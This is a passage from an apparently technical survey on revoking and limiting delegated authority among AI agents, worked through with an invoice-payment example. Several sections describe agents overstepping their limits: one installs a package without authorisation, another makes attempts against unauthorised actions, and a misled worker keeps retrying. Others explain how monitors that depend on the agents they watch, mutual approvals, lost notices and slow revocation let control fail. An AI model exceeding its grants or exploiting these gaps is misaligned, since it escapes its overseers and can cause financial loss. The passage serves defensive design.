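The subtraction rule works only where any one valid chain is enough to authorise an agent. Suppose the company requires both M and the legal department to authorise payments above $10,000, and both have authorised Q. If the legal department withdraws its authorisation, Q is still reachable from M, so the rule would let Q continue making large payments with only one approval.

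Zhu and Wang handle this by listing the smallest sets of root principals that are sufficient together. Suppose the finance director, F, can also authorise large payments alone and has done so for Q. Q's permission then has two sufficient sets, {M, L} and {F}. When a root withdraws, the system deletes every set that contains it. Q keeps the permission if at least one set remains:

| Who withdraws | Sufficient sets that remain | May Q make large payments? |
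|---|---|---|
| L | {F} | Yes, on F's authority |
| F | {M, L} | Yes, on the authority of M and L |
| L and F | None | No |

This method can also express a rule such as "any two of three", which gives the sets {M, L}, {M, F} and {L, F}. But the number of sets grows quickly. Requiring any five of ten managers gives 252 sets, so a company with such rules would do better to store the rule and count the current approvals.

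If F's approval keeps Q active after L withdraws, the system must still explicitly move each unfinished payment to F's authority, as Zhu and Wang require for any shared agent. The payment must not change during the move, so that Q can't use the transfer to raise the amount. Agents working for Q don't move with it automatically either. Each needs its own decision or must be explicitly included in the decision about Q.

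Some systems count approvals only once. Ibrahim and Li suggest checking that enough principals have approved before the central graph accepts a group delegation. That check would not remove the delegation if an approver later withdrew their approval. For the withdrawal to take effect, the company would have to store each approval as a condition that the gateway checks whenever the agent acts.

### What the grant register must remember

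A current list of who may do what is enough for the gateways to make today's decisions, but not to work out who loses authority after a revocation. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Suppose that in two companies M has authorised P and P has authorised Q, but in the second M has also authorised Q directly. P and Q can do the same things in both companies, and even a complete record of who can reach whom along the delegation links would be identical. But if M revokes P's grant, Q must stop in the first company and may carry on in the second.

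The number of such hidden differences grows fast as agents are added. Choi and colleagues start with agents in a single line, each authorised by the one before, and add direct grants that skip over some of them. These extra grants don't change who can reach whom. With five agents there are ten possible shortcuts, and so 1,024 sets of grants that look the same today. Any two of these sets will require different decisions after some series of revocations.

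Choi and colleagues also prove how much a system has to store to get every future decision right. With N agents and one permission that nobody can revoke, it needs about N bits, one for each agent. If people can revoke grants in any order, it needs on the order of N² bits, roughly one for each possible link. For 1,000 agents, that is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is small for a database. A company could reduce the storage by allowing each agent only one grantor, but then no agent could have a second source of authority to fall back on.

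The requirement matters more if the company relies on a language model's memory or a short summary of past events. Choi and colleagues tested models on pairs of cases that had the same current permissions but needed opposite answers, and counted a pair only if the model got both right:

| Model | What it received | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | The full history | 30 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 | A 256-token extract | 0 of 32 |
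| Qwen3.6 | An exact record of the grants | 94 of 96 |
| Qwen3.6 | Notes it had updated itself | 57 of 96 |
| Gemma 4 | An exact record of the grants | 88 of 96 |
| Gemma 4 | Notes it had updated itself | 61 of 96 |

GPT-5.6 could not have succeeded with the extracts, because they were identical for both cases in each pair. The results for Qwen and Gemma are more informative about models, since an exact record would have fitted in the space they had for notes. Some of their notes omitted a grant that another grant depended on. In other cases, the notes were good enough to answer the test questions, but the model still answered wrongly. These cases were small and artificial, but the results are a good reason to leave the calculation to an ordinary program. In a separate test, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two sets of runs. All eight took effect in the set where the system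 only advised the model, and none did in the set where a gateway checked the grants first.

**Which grant a link depends on.** Suppose again that Q and L have both given V access to the supplier files, and that V has passed L's access on to W. L then withdraws its grant. V still has access through Q, so a simple search would find a path from M through V to W and wrongly let W continue, even though M's grant never allowed V to pass anything on.

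Griffiths and Wade foresaw this in 1976 and let users label a grant with its source. V's grant to W would carry L's label and would be revoked when L withdrew its grant, even if V still held other grants. The parent-grant number in the company's register can serve the same purpose, as long as the search follows those numbers and not just the agents' names.

**What happens when authority returns.** If M revokes P's grant and gives P a new one the next day, Q may or may not regain its authority too. Choi and colleagues analyse both possibilities. In one, the register keeps P's link to Q while P has no authority, and P's new grant reactivates it. In the other, the system deletes every link whose grantor has lost its authority, so P has to appoint Q again. Keeping the links suits a suspension, which should be easy to lift. After a revocation, the company should delete them, or a forgotten agent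 could regain the power to pay.

### Restricting a branch without revoking it

Revoking a delegation affects the agents below it in the chain, but a security problem can also affect agents further up. If V has read a malicious document while checking a supplier, Q may be about to make a payment based on what V reports, and P may be planning the afternoon's work around Q's payments. The company can respond without revoking any delegations by reducing the agents' current permissions while it investigates.

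Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, set out rules for doing so in both directions. Each request comes with a verified delegation chain and belongs to a branch of the work. The gateway allows only the actions that pass three tests at once:

current permissions = delegated limit ∩ what the branch may do now ∩ what the agents' security states allow

A branch can be in normal, restricted or "jail" mode. In jail mode, its agents might be able to read approved diagnostic files but not write, publish or delegate.

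Khan and Syed work through a chain in which a user authorises agent A, A authorises B, and B authorises C to read and write. The company could apply the same decisions to the invoice run:

| Event | Decision in the worked example | Equivalent in the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| A's security gets worse, and the policy treats this as relevant to writing | C may read but not write | P shows signs of tampering, so Q may draft payments but not send them |
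| The record of A's security is missing or out of date | C may not write | Nobody can confirm P's condition, so Q may not send payments |
| C reads untrusted content | C's branch enters jail mode; other branches continue | V reads a malicious document while working for Q, so payments on that branch stop while R keeps reading invoices |
| An agent outside the chain has a problem | No change | W has a fault in its legal work, so Q continues |

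The policy specifies which agents matter for which actions. Khan and Syed don't want an event at C to count as proof that A and B are compromised, so A can continue unrelated work. One bad document can stop work across the company if the policy is too broad, while a policy that is too narrow can let Q pay a fraudster on V's advice.

The last row also shows that misleading text can cross between branches, because the branches are based on grants of authority and the text spreads through whatever the agents read. W is outside the chain from M to Q, but V uses W's output in its legal work. If V keeps one memory for both jobs, something W wrote can affect a supplier check. The company would need to separate V's memories or treat both branches as affected.

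Khan and Syed offer these worked traces and proofs about the rules, but no experiment. Nobody has measured how quickly the rules contain an attack or how much sound work they interrupt. Khan and Syed also accept that an ordinary policy system might do as well if it received the same information about the chain. Jail mode only refuses requests at the gateway, so the company also needs a sandbox to isolate a running agent from other programs.

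### Agents that authorise each other

So far, every chain has run in one direction. Suppose instead that the company sets no limit on how far agents may delegate, and they make these grants:

| Time | Grant of the power to pay |
|---|---|
| 9:05 | P to Q |
| 9:10 | Q to a second payment agent, S |
| 9:15 | S back to Q, so that Q can finish what S starts |
| 9:20 | Q to a third payment agent, T |

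Attenuation allows all four grants, since each passes on no more authority than the grantor has. At eleven o'clock, P revokes its grant to Q. A simple program checks whether Q still has a grantor, finds S, and leaves Q's authority in place. It would do the same for S, which has a grant from Q. Q and S now authorise each other and T continues under Q, but no person's authority supports any of them.

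Griffiths and Wade identified this fault in database permissions. The reliable test checks whether a chain of grants still leads back to the source of the authority, which in their case was the user who created the table. A search from M can no longer reach Q, S or T, so all three lose the power to pay. The search finishes despite the loop because it marks each agent only once.

Tracing every chain was a burden for the computers of 1976, so Griffiths and Wade found a way to get rid of unsupported loops from the times of the grants. A grant stands only if the grantor had already received the permission when making it. When someone revokes a grant, the program finds the recipient's earliest remaining grant and cancels everything the recipient passed on before then. It repeats this for each agent whose incoming grants have changed:

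1. Q's earliest remaining grant is S's, from 9:15. Q's grant to S dates from 9:10, so the program cancels it. Q's 9:20 grant to T survives for now.
2. S has no grants left, so the program cancels S's grant to Q.
3. Q has no grants left either, so the program cancels Q's grant to T.

Checking timestamps and checking reachability can give different answers. Suppose there is no loop, Q gave V the job of checking suppliers at 9:30, and M now wants to replace P but keep Q and V. At 11:05 M authorises Q directly, and at 11:10 M revokes P's grant. A search from M still reaches Q and then V, so both keep working. Under the timestamp rule, Q keeps its authority but V loses the supplier checks, because Q's remaining grant, from M, came after Q appointed V.

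This follows from Griffiths and Wade's principle that a revocation should leave the records as if the grant had never existed. Without P's grant, Q would have had nothing to pass on at 9:30. The principle makes sense if the grant was a mistake, but it is inconvenient in a planned handover, where the non-cascading revocation that Bertino and colleagues later proposed would fit better.

Q might appoint V again at 11:06, after receiving M's direct grant. The original mechanism would still remove V, because when one user repeated a grant to another, it stored only the earliest time. In 1978 Ronald Fagin showed that this could deny people privileges they ought to have. His corrected version records every repeated grant, so it would revoke the 9:30 grant but keep the one from 11:06, and V could continue checking suppliers.

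For a single company, reachability is now the simpler choice because the search takes so little time. Timestamps also require each grant to have a later time than the one before it. One database can guarantee this, but agents at several companies with separate clocks can't unless they agree on the order of events.

Other designs rule out loops. The system that Ibrahim and Li build on requires an authorization graph without them. Liu and colleagues treat each new invocation of an agent as a separate node, so Q at 9:05 and Q at 9:15 are two nodes. The second depends on the first through S, and revoking P's grant removes both. A company that imports its workflow code has to convert loops in this way, since 29 of the 47 workflow graphs that Liu and colleagues extracted contained them.

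### Tasks that go round in circles

Agents can also pass work around a loop while every grant remains valid. Suppose P sends Q an invoice with an unreadable total. Q returns it with a request for clarification, P adds a sentence and sends it again, and Q returns it again. No revocation is due, because both agents are acting within their authority. But the company pays for each call to the model, and a step in the loop that sends a message or a payment may do so many times.

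Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops with no reliable way to end. Their tool flagged 74, and manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The most common kinds were repeated attempts after an error, repeated tool calls, and conversations between agents with no limit on the number of turns. In a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a template, when the model returned an empty answer, the program prompted it again for "a real output", with no limit on the number of attempts.

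Fewer than 1 per cent of the projects had a confirmed fault, but the true number is higher, because two other methods found seven faults that the tool had missed. However, Hou and colleagues found these loops by reading code, which shows that a loop could run forever but not how often one does.

All 68 faults lacked a strong limit on the path that repeats. A limit elsewhere in the program may not help. Suppose agent Q can try each invoice ten times, but agent P can send it back to Q ten times, and Q restarts its count each time. Q can then make 100 attempts. If another agent above P could restart P ten times, the total would be 1,000. The counter therefore has to count attempts across the whole task, and no agent in the loop should be able to reset it.

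A token's depth limit doesn't solve this problem either, because when Q returns the invoice and P sends it out again, the chain below P is never more than one link long.

Muruaga combines the depth limit with a session budget, which includes ceilings on computing costs and on the number of irreversible effects. The infrastructure keeps the count, and the ceilings can only fall as authority passes down the chain. For M's company, a ceiling of 200 model calls and 40 payments for the day's invoices would end any loop, whatever path it took. Agents working in parallel would have to share one count, as with M's $50,000.

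*LCM* (2026), a design for managing what agents keep in memory, uses a rule that prevents endless delegation without a depth limit. Otherwise, an agent could give its whole task to a copy of itself, which could do the same. *LCM* lets an agent delegate work only if it keeps part of the task. An agent with 40 invoices could pass on at most 39, so the chain would have to end within 40 steps. No runaway delegation occurred in the design's tests.

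That guarantee holds only if someone other than the agent measures the task, using a measure that can't keep shrinking forever. Counting invoices works well, but an agent told to "investigate this supplier" could always claim to have kept a small part of the job. The rule also covers only work that moves down the chain. P and Q could still send the same invoice back and forth, so the company needs a budget either way.

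### Monitors that depend on the agents they watch

Q appointed V to check the suppliers that Q wants to pay, and Q can also remove V from that job. The payment gateway requires V to confirm new accounts, which limits the damage, but V still depends on Q for its position.

The calculation that finds the effects of a revocation can also find this kind of loop before anything goes wrong. The company removes the watched agent from the graph and checks whether the monitor still has the permissions it needs to monitor. Without Q, V loses its permission to check suppliers, so V depends on Q. If M gives V that permission directly, V passes the test and can also check suppliers for whichever agent replaces Q.

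The same problem can defeat a rule that two agents must agree. Companies use separation of duties to stop one person from completing a sensitive task alone, for example by having one employee prepare a payment and another approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a warning that agents can get round this by passing requests through each other. If Q approves S's payments and S approves Q's, the records show two approvers for every payment, although one malicious invoice may have influenced both. A stricter gateway would reject an approval if the approver's authority came from the requesting agent, as when S had appointed Q and Q approved S's payment. But it would not catch two agents with separate grants that had both read the same invoice, so the monitor needs different information and authority from the agent it monitors.

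*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a case in which that separation partly worked. A deployed agent installed a software package without authorisation after reading ordinary content that nobody had written as an attack. A second agent, which ran on a different company's model and had not seen that content, found and removed the package during a routine review the next morning. But it missed 107 unauthorised directories and damage to the first agent's list of skills, both of which a detailed investigation found days later. This is only one incident, and the second agent acted after the installation, so the case supports independent review more than it supports relying on such a review to stop a payment.

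Revoking an agent's authority can also cancel holds placed by a monitor whose own authority depends on that agent. Suppose V has put a hold on a payment, and P then revokes Q's grant because of V's warning. V's permission to check suppliers came through Q, so V loses it too. If the gateway enforces a hold only while the agent that placed it has authority, the revocation would release the suspicious payment. The gateway should keep the hold until somebody with the power to restore payments resolves it.

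## Making a revocation take effect in time

Once the company knows which agents should lose authority, it still has to stop their requests. Q can keep paying until the gateways refuse it, and the revocation delay before that happens has four parts:

- Detection runs from the first sign of trouble to the alarm.
- Decision runs from the alarm to the order to suspend or revoke.
- Delivery runs from the order to its arrival at the gateways.
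- Enforcement runs from its arrival until every gateway refuses the agent.

### Counting the requests that get through

Suppose a malicious invoice has misled Q, which now sends two payment requests a second. The monitor takes 10 seconds to raise an alarm, and a manager takes another 60 seconds to decide what to do. The gateways check only Q's token, which remains valid for 300 seconds after the manager's decision. Q can therefore make up to 740 requests in 370 seconds. If the monitor suspends Q without waiting for the manager, and the gateways apply the suspension within one second, Q can make up to 22 requests in 11 seconds.

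The table also covers the two arrangements in between, for a case in which every request sends $400 to a thief and $32,000 of M's limit remains.

| Who decides, and how Q stops | Delay | Requests | Loss without a limit | Loss with M's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager decides; token expires | 370 s | 740 | $296,000 | $32,000 |
| Monitor decides; token expires | 310 s | 620 | $248,000 | $32,000 |
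| Manager decides; gateways act in 1 s | 71 s | 142 | $56,800 | $32,000 |
| Monitor decides; gateways act in 1 s | 11 s | 22 | $8,800 | $8,800 |

Automating the decision saves little if the token stays valid for another five minutes. Delivering the revocation faster saves much more, even if the manager still takes a minute to decide. With both, no money leaves while the manager decides whether to revoke Q's authority or restore it.

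The last column shows the effect of a $32,000 spending limit. Q reaches the limit after 80 payments, or 40 seconds, so in the first three rows it has spent the full amount before the gateways stop it. The limit caps the loss however slow the revocation is, but only the fast automatic suspension keeps the loss below $32,000.

The payment service has to enforce the spending limit itself, using one spending record for all its gateways. This limit doesn't limit file leaks, so the company would need a separate cap on the number of records an agent may read.

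### Detection in practice

Ten seconds is an optimistic figure for detection. Delinea (2026), a vendor of access controls for AI agents, surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 500 employees in eight countries. Fewer than one in five organisations detected their latest case of an agent exceeding its scope while it was happening, and 55 per cent took a day or longer. An agent making two requests a second can make 172,800 in a day, and after that delay it hardly matters whether delivering the revocation takes one second or five minutes.

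The same survey found that 42 per cent of the leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when its session ended, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*. About half checked access against policy in real time. Some organisations could revoke a credential at once but took longer to end the open session, so the tool could keep working in the meantime.

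Two other vendors' surveys found similar results. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 32 per cent of organisations could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55 per cent needed hours and manual steps. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) reports that 26 per cent of companies on average can revoke an agent's access in minutes, compared with 50 per cent of the most advanced companies. All three vendors sell products for this problem, and their figures are based on respondents' reports, not measured delays.

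### Limits that hold at any speed

The danger of a slow revocation grows with the speed of the agent. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, expresses this as a product:

possible unauthorised requests = request rate × token lifetime

If a token lasts 60 seconds, a person who makes one request a second can make up to 60 requests after losing authority, while an agent that makes 100 a second can make up to 6,000. A token lifetime short enough for people may therefore be far too long for agents.

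Parakhin proposes tokens that expire after a set number of operations. After a revocation, an agent with a token good for n operations can perform at most n more, however fast it works, because it must then ask the server for a new token and the server refuses. These renewals add traffic. If a token covers 50 operations, 2 per cent of operations require a renewal, and at 10 operations the share is 10 per cent.

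In a simulation, Parakhin revoked the authority of an agent that made 100 requests in every time step. The agent made 6,000 unauthorised requests when the system waited for a 60-step token to expire, 2,400 when it checked the agent's status every 23 steps, 500 when it pushed the revocation over a network with a five-step delay, and 50 when it used a token limited to 50 operations. These results follow almost directly from the formulas built into the simulator. Parakhin reports that the result for periodic checks matches the formula exactly, but the calculation uses a network delay of one step. With the stated delay of five steps, the formula gives a maximum of 2,800 requests, not 2,400.

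The count is not always the tightest limit. In a second simulation, ten slower agents shared a chain of payment authority. Pushed revocations allowed an average of 14.9 unauthorised operations, compared with 32.3 under operation counts, because each agent had its own allowance of 60. Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could also use its last few operations on the most harmful ones it can find.

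For payments, the company can set the limit in dollars instead. The payment service could release M's remaining $32,000 in instalments of $4,000 and check Q's grant before releasing each one. After a revocation, Q could then spend at most $4,000, even if no notice of the revocation reached the payment service. All the payment agents would have to share each instalment.

### Expiry, lookups, pushed events and heartbeats

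A gateway can learn that Q has lost its authority in four ways.

**Short expiry.** The company issues tokens that last a few minutes and revokes Q's access by not renewing its token. It doesn't have to notify the gateway, but Q can keep using its current token until it expires. According to Microsoft's documentation, the company experimented with shorter tokens in its identity service, Entra, and found that they made the service less reliable and worse to use without removing the risk.

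**Lookup on every request.** The gateway checks Q's entry in the grant register on every request. If the register is up to date, the gateway stops Q at its next request after revocation, but every request adds a query. Microsoft does not offer such lookups for Entra tokens because it considers a round trip for every request too much overhead, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026).

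With **pushed security events**, the authorization server notifies the gateways when something changes. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way to do this. A transmitter sends signed events to receivers, or receivers collect them at intervals. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events, which a receiver can use to reduce the access of "human or robotic users". The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both specifications as final. The CAEP Interoperability Profile, meant to help products from different vendors work together, was still under revision in September 2026 (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

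**Heartbeats.** A controlling agent or server regularly sends Q a signed message, and the gateway accepts Q only if Q presents a recent one. To revoke Q, the company stops sending it heartbeats.

| Mechanism | Longest delay after the order | Load | During a network failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | The rest of the token's life | One renewal per agent per token | Q continues until its token expires; sound agents also stop if they cannot renew |
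| Lookup | Until the next request, if the register is current | One query per request | The gateway must choose between refusing everyone and trusting everyone |
| Pushed event | Seconds to minutes if the event arrives; otherwise until the token expires | One message per gateway for each change | A gateway that misses the event keeps accepting Q |
| Heartbeat | A fixed number of seconds | One small message per agent per interval | Q stops on time, and so do sound agents that receive no heartbeats |

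A company can combine pushed events with short-lived tokens. With pushed events alone, a lost message could leave Q active indefinitely, but a five-minute token would limit the harm to five minutes. Microsoft instead lets clients that support CAEP events receive tokens lasting up to 28 hours, compared with a default of one hour, because it relies on events rather than expiry to end access. At two requests a second, a missed event could then allow 201,600 requests.

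### Delays at large cloud services

Ghifiardi's single gateway cut off a client in 303 milliseconds, but a cloud service has to update servers around the world. The table shows the delays researchers found after they or an administrator withdrew access, and how many requests Q could send in that time at two a second.

| Service and credential | Delay | Requests Q could send |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS), access key | About 4 seconds | 8 |
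| Google, service account key | About 5 seconds | 10 |
| Microsoft SharePoint and Teams, most events | 10 to 40 seconds | 20 to 80 |
| Google, new type of Gemini key | About 1 minute | 120 |
| Microsoft Exchange, most events | Up to 5 minutes | 600 |
| Google, ordinary API key | About 8 to 23 minutes | 960 to 2,760 |
| Microsoft, token without CAEP support | Up to 90 minutes | 10,800 |

The Google figures come from *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026), published by the security company Aikido. Leon deleted ten ordinary keys and sent three to five requests a second with each until they stopped working. The median delay was about 16 minutes. Until then, some requests succeeded and others failed, because the deletion had reached only some of Google's servers. One minute after deletion, 79 per cent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 per cent in another. A thief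 could keep trying until a request reached a server that still accepted the key. An operator who tests a deleted key once and sees it refused cannot conclude that every server will refuse it.

Google told users in its console that a deleted key could no longer make requests, and gave them no way to check or speed up the revocation. Google first declined to treat the delay as a fault, but reopened Leon's report on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug. The difference between 5 seconds and 23 minutes within one company suggests that much of the delay comes from the credential's design, which is a reason to check how fast a type of key can be revoked before giving one to an agent.

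A lookup can be out of date in the same way if it reaches an old copy of the register. AWS warns customers that its management interface shows a permission change immediately, but the part of the system that approves or denies requests may take "several seconds or longer" to apply it. An operator can therefore see that Q's permission has been deleted while a server elsewhere still accepts Q's requests.

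The Microsoft measurements in the table come from Insinuator, whose researchers tested each combination of service and event three times and checked every ten seconds. They are a rough guide to typical delays. Microsoft's documentation allows up to 15 minutes for an event to take effect. Breaking a network location rule had an immediate effect in every test, because the service receives the address with each request and doesn't have to wait for an event.

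High-risk alerts were the slowest type of event, often taking two to five minutes even at the faster services. Entra must compute the user's risk score before it can notify anyone. A company that relies on such a score to stop an agent should include this delay when it estimates how long a revocation will take.

Coverage was a bigger problem than speed. Insinuator found that only 33 of 740 Microsoft services supported the events. The client also chooses with each request whether to ask for a token that responds to events, so a thief with a stolen refresh token can ask for one that doesn't. Outside companies have no public interface for connecting their own services, which would rule out M's payment gateway. If M's company builds a similar system, the authorization server should decide what kind of token Q gets.

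Withdrawing access and restoring it can take different amounts of time. Microsoft says that when an administrator re-enables a disabled account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change and Exchange takes 35 to 40. After a false alarm, the clerk could clear Q in five minutes and still have to wait half an hour for it to resume. This is a reason to suspend Q in the gateway's record of current permissions rather than disable its account.

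### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, gives a fixed upper limit on how long an agent can continue after the operator shuts down the agent above it. For P and Q, the scheme works like this:

1. Every ten seconds, P signs the number of the current interval and sends the signed message to its agents. This message is the heartbeat.
2. When Q makes a request, the gateway sends it a random challenge. Q signs the challenge together with P's latest heartbeat.
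3. The gateway checks that the heartbeat is recent, that P signed it, that Q's credential belongs to P, and that Q signed the challenge.

The gateway needs only its own clock and a stored copy of P's public key, so it can do all this without a network connection to the authorization server. If the operator shuts P down, the heartbeats stop and Q's last one soon becomes too old, so no revocation message has to reach Q or the gateway.

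The longest time that Q can continue after the shutdown is

maximum delay = credential window + heartbeat interval + clock error

The credential window is the greatest age at which the gateway accepts a heartbeat. The gateway counts age in whole intervals. If the window is 30 seconds and the interval is 10 seconds, it accepts a heartbeat from up to three intervals ago, so one that P signs at 11:00:00 works until 11:00:40. If the gateway's clock is one second slow, that heartbeat works until 11:00:41. A clock that is 30 seconds slow would extend the delay to 70 seconds, while a fast clock would make the gateway refuse agents in good standing too early.

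Deochake measured a delay of 39.2 seconds with these settings, against a calculated maximum of 40. With a two-second interval, the delay was 7.8 seconds against a maximum of 8. Completely disconnecting an agent from the network also stopped it after 8 seconds. In a stress test with three levels of agents, the last one stopped at 8.16 seconds, slightly over the stated maximum.

Deochake then tested the scheme on agents running on the language model GPT-4o-mini. After the orchestrating agent stopped running, five workers with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds before the test ended. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. In a hierarchy of 49 agents on four levels, all 48 agents below the root lost access within 16 seconds, under the 20-second maximum. A worker that read an instruction to ignore authentication errors kept trying,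 but the gateway refused all ten attempts.

Deochake describes the delay as 90 times shorter than under OAuth, based on comparing 40 seconds with a token that lasts an hour. It is 7.5 times shorter than with a five-minute token. The 40-second maximum starts when the operator shuts P down, so the company has to add the time it takes to detect the problem and decide what to do. If the manager makes the decision in the invoice example, the total would be 10 + 60 + 40 = 110 seconds, or 220 requests.

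Lost heartbeats can also stop agents that have done nothing wrong. In a simulation where the network lost 10 per cent of messages, gateways wrongly refused 0.15 per cent of requests with a 30-second window and 1.11 per cent with a 10-second window. Sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced the 30-second figure to 0.01 per cent. These results assume that messages are lost independently. In a real outage many are lost together, and after about 40 seconds every agent stops.

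The scheme is less suited to removing Q alone, because shutting down P also stops R. Deochake suggests that P could leave Q off the list of recipients, but P sends the same heartbeat to all its agents, so R could pass Q a copy and Q could keep working. The scheme also gives each agent a single parent, so V would need separate credentials for its work for Q and for L. And if P is misled but still running, it will keep sending heartbeats. M's company could avoid these problems by having the authorization server send a separate heartbeat for each grant. An operator could then stop G3 and leave the rest running, but the server would have to send more messages.

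An attacker who copied the key that signs the heartbeats could sign new ones indefinitely. The company would then have to tell every gateway to stop trusting the key, which requires a working network. Deochake proposes keeping the key in secure hardware that does not release it even if an attacker controls the agent's software.

### Why confirmation of receipt does not prove enforcement

With pushed events, an operator usually sees a confirmation that the notice arrived, but this may mean only that it reached the first of several systems. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

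| Stage | What has happened | In the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The authorization server marks Q's grant as revoked |
| C1 | The sender has stored a signed notice in its queue | The notice is ready to go out |
| C2 | The receiving system has acknowledged the notice | The payment department's security server answers "accepted" |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and saved the notice | The notice is on that server's disk |
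| C4 | Every gateway has begun to refuse the agent and returned a receipt | All the payment gateways refuse Q |
| C5 | No effect has come through those gateways during a set period | The bank's records show no new payment from Q |

Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only when C0, C4 and C5 all hold. They also prove that no program can tell from C0 to C3 alone whether a revocation is complete. Suppose the records of those four stages are identical on two mornings. On the first, the security server sends the notice to every gateway, and they all refuse Q. On the second, the connection to one gateway fails, so that gateway still accepts Q and a payment goes out. A program that reads only those records must give the same answer on both mornings, so it cannot confirm the first revocation without wrongly confirming the second.

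Given the proof, the company must either collect evidence from the gateways and the bank or rely on a stronger guarantee about how the gateways behave, such as the one heartbeats provide. If every gateway refuses Q without a recent heartbeat, and the clocks and software work as designed, the company knows after 41 seconds that Q has stopped, even if it hears from none of the gateways.

Liu and colleagues ran their test on 16 machines, with eight gateways on Amazon's cloud. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent the revocations to two receivers, and each receiver passed them on to four gateways. After each revocation, the test program sent 225 calls under the withdrawn authority. Every call that got through created a file or a database row, and the researchers checked the storage directly instead of relying on the gateways' responses.

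When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225 calls. The researchers then blocked only the connections from receiver B to its four gateways. B still acknowledged and saved each notice, so the process looked complete up to C3. But B's gateways had not received the revocation, and all 112 calls assigned to them took effect. Once the researchers restored the connections, the gateways again refused every call.

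The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of 16 machines. The share of 112 out of 225 (49.8 per cent) follows from the design, since B controlled half the gateways. The experiment shows what such a fault can do, but it doesn't measure how often one occurs. Liu and colleagues got the same 112 effects from a smaller system with a different policy engine, so the problem isn't limited to their gateway software.

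The calls on the 16 machines came from a fixed list, but a real agent may react to a refusal by giving up or trying something else. Liu and colleagues therefore gave ten tasks with files and databases to an existing test agent running on GPT-4.1-mini. After the agent's first tool call, the test program revoked the agent's authority and waited for both receivers to confirm the notice before the agent continued.

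| | Gateways enforced the revocation | Receivers had the notice, but the gateways did not enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Later calls by the agent | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Effects on files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The refused agent made far fewer calls because it usually stopped soon after a refusal. Not every call by the other agent changed something, and in 4 of its 20 runs nothing changed. The agent also completed only 4 of 60 runs correctly across the whole test. The test is therefore good evidence that an agent can keep causing effects after confirmed delivery, but not of how much damage a more capable agent would do.

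Gateway receipts aren't quite enough either. A faulty gateway may return a receipt and still let a call through, and a payment order that the bank accepted before the revocation may still go out. Liu and colleagues wrote a monitoring program that waits for both the receipts and evidence about effects. Once it detects an effect after the revocation, a late receipt can't change its verdict to "complete". In eight prepared cases, only one of which was complete, the program made no mistakes. Relying on C3 gave seven false reports of completion, and relying on C4 gave five. The researchers designed these cases themselves, and the verdict covers only the gateways and calls on the program's list.

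M's company therefore needs a full list of the gateways that accept Q's token. It should keep each notice open until every gateway on the list has answered, and resend it to any that has not. In a related test, Keycloak marked a notice as delivered as soon as the first receiver acknowledged it, so a gateway that had missed it could not have collected it later.

Recovering missed revocation notices helps but requires more messages. Liu and colleagues modelled 1,000 gateways, with somebody blocking notices to a fifth of them. When each gateway periodically read a log of revocations, it accepted an average of 50.5 calls it should have refused. When the system pushed notices and gateways could also get missed ones from each other, the average fell to 0.9, but the number of messages per gateway rose from six to eight. With notices to half the gateways blocked, the average was only 1.7, but each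 gateway needed 9.5 messages, above the ceiling of 8.1 that the researchers had set in advance.

### When the gateway cannot tell whether a grant is still valid

When the gateway can't reach the register or hasn't received a heartbeat, it can either refuse requests (failing closed) or allow them (failing open).

Deochake argues for refusing requests when a status check fails, wherever a rogue agent could do irreversible harm. Liu and colleagues don't recommend one rule for all systems. In their model, when a fifth of status checks failed, gateways that refused on error blocked a fifth of legitimate use. Lookups took 600 messages whether or not the gateway refused on error, compared with eight for pushed notices with repair.

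For M's company, the threshold is 0.625 per cent, the same as for suspending Q after an alarm. Allowing payments while the register is unreachable makes sense only if there is a lower chance than that that Q's authority has been revoked and the gateway hasn't received the revocation. The chance may well be lower on an ordinary day, but the company can't rely on the everyday figure during an outage, because an attacker may have caused the outage to block a revocation.

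Suppose instead that, during an outage, the gateway lets Q pay known suppliers up to a total of $1,000 but holds payments to new accounts until the connection returns. If the supplier payments avoid half of the $200 that an hour's delay costs, the company risks $1,000 to save $100, which is worthwhile if the chance of losing the $1,000 is below 10 per cent.

The gateway must store this rule and track how much of the $1,000 has been used, because it can't check the register during the outage. If the company has several payment gateways that can't reach each other, each needs a fixed share of the allowance, such as $250 each for four gateways.

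## Stopping work that is already under way

A gateway that refuses Q's next request does not stop the requests it accepted earlier. By eleven o'clock, Q may have queued some payments, scheduled others for the afternoon and started helpers of its own. Some of this work can reach the bank even after Q's token no longer works and Q has stopped running.

### A payment that outlives its token

Suppose Q orders a $4,000 payment two minutes before the operator revokes its grant:

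| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:58 | The payment gateway checks Q's token, which is still valid, and puts the order in a queue |
| 11:00 | The operator revokes Q's grant, G3, and every gateway begins to refuse Q |
| 11:01 | Q's process exits |
| 11:04 | The program that empties the queue signs in to the bank with the payment department's own key and sends the order |
| 11:05 | The bank pays, but its reply gets lost |
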